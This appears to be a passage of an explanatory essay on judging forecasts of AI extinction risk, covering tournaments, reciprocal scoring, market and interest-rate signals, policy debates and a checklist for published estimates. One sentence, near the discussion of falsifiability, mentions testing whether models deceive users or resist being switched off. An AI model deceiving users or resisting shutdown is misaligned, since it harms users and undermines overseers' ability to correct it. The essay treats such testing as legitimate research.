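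Scoring extinction forecasts is biased as well as slow. People can score them only if humanity survives, which favours whoever gave the lowest odds of extinction. A forecaster who said "one in a million" would get an excellent score even if the true chance had been 50%. P(good) is easier to score, because people would be around to see a good outcome and most of the disappointing ones.

### Track records on nearer questions

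People who have forecast well before may not be reliable judges of long-term odds. The superforecasters identified in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's tournaments earned their reputation on questions with answers within a year or two. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) calls such tournaments "misaligned" with the study of existential risk, because feedback comes slowly and nearer events that could stand in for the distant one are hard to find.

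Tetlock has also scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which national borders would move. This suggests expertise can help with long-range forecasts on some subjects, but the finding may not apply to AI, which changes faster than either of these.

AI systems can build a track record faster than people, since they can answer thousands of questions. Metaculus regularly compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by 20 points per question, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. Metaculus's leaderboard still ranked the professionals above individual bots when that analysis appeared, but AI has improved so quickly that neither result is a good guide to how well bots forecast in late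 2026.

Results from ForecastBench, another running comparison, are harder to interpret. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports Brier scores (lower is better) of about 0.039 for superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI on questions taken from prediction markets. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the result. In July the Forecasting Research Institute said AI had reached parity. Dominus (2026) replied in *The Copier Line* that forecasters see the market price during the test, and that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August scored worse than that price. None had reliably beaten it, so a program that copied the price would have looked like an expert.

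There is no reliable market price for whether AI will go well, so forecasters cannot copy one. An AI's answer might also reflect what its developers trained it to say about AI, even if it has a good record on elections and oil prices.

### Rewarding people for predicting each other

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to reward careful work on questions that nobody can settle. The organiser divides skilled forecasters into two groups and pays each person for getting close to the other group's median forecast. A forecaster who expects the other group to research the question properly can best predict their median by estimating the true answer herself.

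The method depends on forecasters expecting others in the group to do careful work. In one of the paper's examples, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize only if they all give the same number. Serious modelling would lead them to 500 million and a quick search to 100 million, while a lazy forecaster would write zero. They could settle on any of the three, because once two of them have chosen a number, the third can win only by matching it. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, they have to do it too.

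Forecasters can also cheat or go wrong in other ways. A forecaster who thinks the other group is too optimistic has a reason to copy its optimism, and one who has read an obscure but important article has a reason to ignore the article. Large teams reduce the second problem, because if each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the article, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. Anonymity makes it harder for friends in different groups to coordinate their answers.

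Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested whether rewarding forecasters for matching a panel of superforecasters works as well as rewarding them for accuracy. They had 1,284 people forecast things like temperatures, oil prices and Covid cases a few weeks ahead. Some could win $100 for accuracy, some could win it for matching the panel, and the rest entered a lottery for it. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median score was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the panel group and −0.34 for the lottery group. The panel group was therefore about as accurate as the accuracy group, though it did slightly worse on a second measure that used the full spread of each forecast.

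The panel in that experiment was competing for accuracy, so anyone trying to match it was indirectly trying to be accurate. But no outcome will arrive in time to correct either group's forecasts of extinction by 2100, so if both groups made the same mistake, each would be rewarded for matching the other.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute used this method in the largest forecasting tournament on existential risk so far, from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. They answered questions alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters or experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. They could win prizes for accuracy and for written explanations that persuaded others. Reciprocal scoring covered questions about the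 years after 2030.

The table gives median forecasts for 2100, from Rose Hadshar's account of the AI results and from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Extinction here means that fewer than 5,000 people are left, and a catastrophe means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
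| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |

The organisers had hoped that four months of argument would bring the groups closer to agreement, but few people changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence impartially. It is less puzzling if people seek support for their existing beliefs when the results are unlikely to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

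Participants who commented on the announcement gave more ordinary explanations. Mostly anonymous users held the discussion in written comments, and one participant often waited more than a week for a reply. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Selection probably matters too, since 42% of the experts but only 9% of the superforecasters had been to an effective altruism meetup, and worry about AI is common in that movement.

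Reciprocal scoring seemed to favour the lower odds. The AI experts who were best at predicting other people's answers gave AI extinction a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole, but there were only five of them. Superforecasters did better than experts mainly at predicting other superforecasters, and Hadshar notes that this may be because they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with each other.

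People's estimates of very small probabilities also depend on the format they answer in. In a related survey, members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages. A member of the institute's staff expected a weaker effect among the tournament's participants, but even a tenfold effect would be larger than the gap between 0.38% and 3%.

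By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the progress that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50.

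Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals did no better than a formula that continued existing trends, though taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot. People's accuracy had no clear relationship to the risk they predicted by 2100, so the results so far don't help us choose between 0.38% and 3%.

The superforecasters gave low odds of extinction only partly because they expected slower progress in AI than has occurred. In a survey after the tournament, participants gave the odds of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that artificial general intelligence exists by 2070. The superforecasters who replied went from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts from 2% to 6%. The experts' odds were therefore still about six times as high as the superforecasters', down from about nine times. The Forecasting Research Institute found something similar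 in its 2026 survey on the economy, where experts disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do than about how soon it would arrive.

### Early indicators

Forecasters can test a long-range view sooner by tying it to nearer events. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that AGI forecasters have no settled forecasts to calibrate on. They suggest agreeing in advance on events that would make forecasters rethink their views, such as AI completing weeks-long software projects without help or automating more than half of AI research.

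Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that by 2030 a large country will pay all its residents a share of the profits from AI. If that happens, she thinks a good outcome is 70% likely, and if not, 35%. Her P(good) today is therefore

0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 35% = 49%

In 2030 we can score her 40% forecast, and she has to move her estimate to either 70% or 35%, or explain why she has changed her mind. But we can't score the 70% or the 35%, which cover most of what we want to know.

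Conditional forecasts can also mislead readers about the effects of a policy. Karger, Monrad and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who expects more Covid deaths if the government requires masks. She may still think masks save lives, because governments are more likely to require them when an epidemic is bad. Emergency laws on AI could look harmful for the same reason if governments pass them only after a disaster. Karger, Monrad and colleagues would instead ask what would happen if the government imposed the policy immediately and everything else stayed the same.

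### Bets that cannot pay

People usually judge odds more carefully when they have money at stake, but a ticket that pays £100 if AI kills everyone is worthless whatever the odds. A ticket that pays £100 if humanity survives will pay in every future where its owner can spend the money, so she should value it like an ordinary bond, and its price doesn't reveal the odds either. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) proves more generally that comparing the prices of two assets that pay out on the same date reveals nothing about the chance of a future in which money has no value.

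A sceptic could instead pay the worried person now and collect later. At an interest rate of 4%, a loan of £100 grows to £148 in ten years. A worried person who thinks there is a 10% chance that nobody will be alive by then should be willing to promise up to £164. But the sceptic has to trust her to repay, and a small doubt about that could cancel the £16 difference.

A less obvious flaw in bets on a good outcome is that their prices can understate how likely people think it is, because money would be worth less to them in a world of abundance. Suppose an extra pound would be worth only a fifth as much to someone in that world as in any other future. If she thought abundance had a 50% chance, she would pay only about £17 for a ticket worth £100 if it came, because she might badly need the £17 if it didn't. In a market full of people like her, the price would imply a 17% chance of abundance,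 even though they all believed the chance was 50%.

### What interest rates can show

Savers and borrowers make a version of the sceptic's loan every day. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term interest rates should therefore reveal whether investors expect AI to transform the world. They start from a standard formula, which in slightly different notation is

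*r* = ρ + θ*g*

Here *r* is the interest rate after inflation and *g* is the growth rate of people's consumption. θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. ρ is the rate at which they discount the future for other reasons, including the chance that they will not live to see it.

With ρ at 1%, θ at 1 and growth of 1%, the interest rate is 2%. If people expected growth of 30%, the rate would be 31%, because hardly anyone would save if they expected to be rich anyway. People who expect to die also have little reason to save. A 5% yearly risk of extinction adds about 5 percentage points to ρ, which raises the interest rate from 2% to 7%. Growth of 6% with no risk of extinction also gives 7%, as does growth of 3% with a yearly risk of 3%. A high rate could therefore mean that investors expect rapid growth, extinction or some of each. Only a low rate is informative,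 because it is evidence against both.

Long-term interest rates were low when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in a forum post, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or investors were badly mistaken. Halperin was still discussing why interest rates did not reflect Silicon Valley's growth forecasts in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026).

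Using data from dozens of countries, Chow and colleagues find that real interest rates tend to be higher when people expect faster growth. But this link can fail if AI keeps inventing things that people badly want, because extra money then stays valuable. People who can't tell whether they will get rich from AI or lose their jobs to it may also save more to be safe, which pushes rates down.

Andrews and Farboodi measured how US government bond yields changed around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner. In a simple model, the average release either lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme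 outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. Extinction and a post-scarcity economy both count as extreme, because extra money would be useless in either.

Good news about AI seems unlikely to make investors expect slower growth, and Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations. AI's profits may go to wealthy people who save most of them and buy bonds, or investors may think AI will improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. More recently, a Reuters columnist linked a rise in long-term yields partly to companies' plans to spend heavily on AI. Borrowing for that spending could push rates up regardless of what anyone believes about 2050. Bond markets seem to respond to AI, but we can't infer P(good) from bond prices.

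### Whether governments should use these odds

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe rest on personal judgement. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire from past fires, and astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid strike from physics, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters of AI catastrophe have no past cases to count and no accepted theory to calculate from. In their view, putting a number on personal judgement makes it look like measurement, which they call laundering speculation through "pseudo-quantification". They conclude that governments should not base policy on these estimates.

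*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* adds that the odds depend on the framework a forecaster starts with. Doom is the default for someone who thinks of AI as a powerful optimiser with the wrong goal, but not for someone who compares building it to risky surgery. On this view, we can't determine which framework is right from the evidence we are collecting now. A commenter replies that people on a planet no meteor had ever hit could still work out from physics that they were in danger if they saw one the size of the Moon approaching. The example shows that a catastrophe can be predicted without precedents, but AI researchers have nothing as reliable as the laws of motion.

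Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that the odds can't be falsified. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a related complaint about the arguments behind the odds, and say those arguments have no standard version for critics to answer. They wrote it for the website of Mechanize, in reply to people who accuse them of doing work that will destroy the world.

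Khlaaf is right that no single outcome could refute a 10% forecast of catastrophe. A 0.001% forecast cannot be refuted either unless the catastrophe happens, so the objection gives no reason to prefer low odds or to believe a high P(good). Some of the claims behind these forecasts are easier to test. For example, researchers can check whether models deceive their users or resist being switched off, and a forecaster who ignores the results deserves less trust.

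Decision theorists have another reply, which is that nobody can avoid odds by refusing to state them. Suppose a safety programme costs £10 billion and would halve the chance of a catastrophe that would do £100 trillion of damage. It is worth the money if the chance of that catastrophe is above

£10 billion / (0.5 × £100 trillion) = 0.02%

A government that considers only expected costs and rejects the programme is acting as if the chance were below the 0.02% threshold, even if nobody there has written down a number. At that threshold, the tournament's superforecasters and experts would both approve the programme, although their estimates of the chance of extinction differ by a factor of eight. If the programme cost £1 trillion, the threshold would be 2% and they would disagree about whether to approve it. At £2 trillion, the threshold would be 4% and both would reject it.

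This shows that governments need to make a judgement about the risk, but not that the published judgements are any good. As Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* explains, the theory requires only that a person's probabilities be consistent with each other, so they can meet that requirement and still be completely wrong. The calculation also requires a value for the damage. If someone treats extinction as infinitely bad, any probability above zero justifies any expense.

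*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at Metaculus, defends using probabilities alongside scenarios and other tools, partly because probabilities let us track who has been right about AI. The tournament's follow-up weakens that argument, since the people who had been right about the near future disagreed about the long-run risk. But because both groups gave numbers, we know that their estimates of extinction risk were eight times apart, a gap that would have been hidden if both had just said "unlikely".

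### Ranges instead of single numbers

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, asks readers to imagine a six-sided die of which they have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6, depending on the unseen sides. Someone who says "about 40%" hides that most of her uncertainty comes from those sides. Looking at them would remove that part of the uncertainty, but the roll would still involve luck.

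P(good) is probably more like this die than like an ordinary one. We don't know how hard it is to control very capable AI, and we could learn more from research. A forecaster who says "20% to 60%" instead of "40%" shows that there is something left to learn.

Ranges are harder to score, because someone who says "0% to 100%" can never be wrong. They are most useful when there is a specific decision to make. A commenter on Gary Marcus's blog, who models AI risk for a PhD, suggests first working out which probability would change what we do. If a policy is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 0.02%, a range of 0.1% to 10% is precise enough. If the threshold is 2%, the risk could be on either side of it, so the government has to decide how cautious to be or pay for research that might narrow the range.

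### A checklist for published estimates

1. What has to happen, to whom and by what date, for the forecast to come true?
2. Does it assume something that may never happen, such as the arrival of AGI?
3. Is it one person's credence, a mean, a median or a share of respondents?
4. How did the organisers find the people who answered, and what do those people gain if others believe them?
5. Has anyone scored the forecaster on nearer questions, and how much do those questions resemble this one?
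6. What could happen in the next two years that would change the number, and what would it change to?
7. How far does the estimate move if the wording or one doubtful assumption changes?
8. Would any number in that range lead to a different decision?
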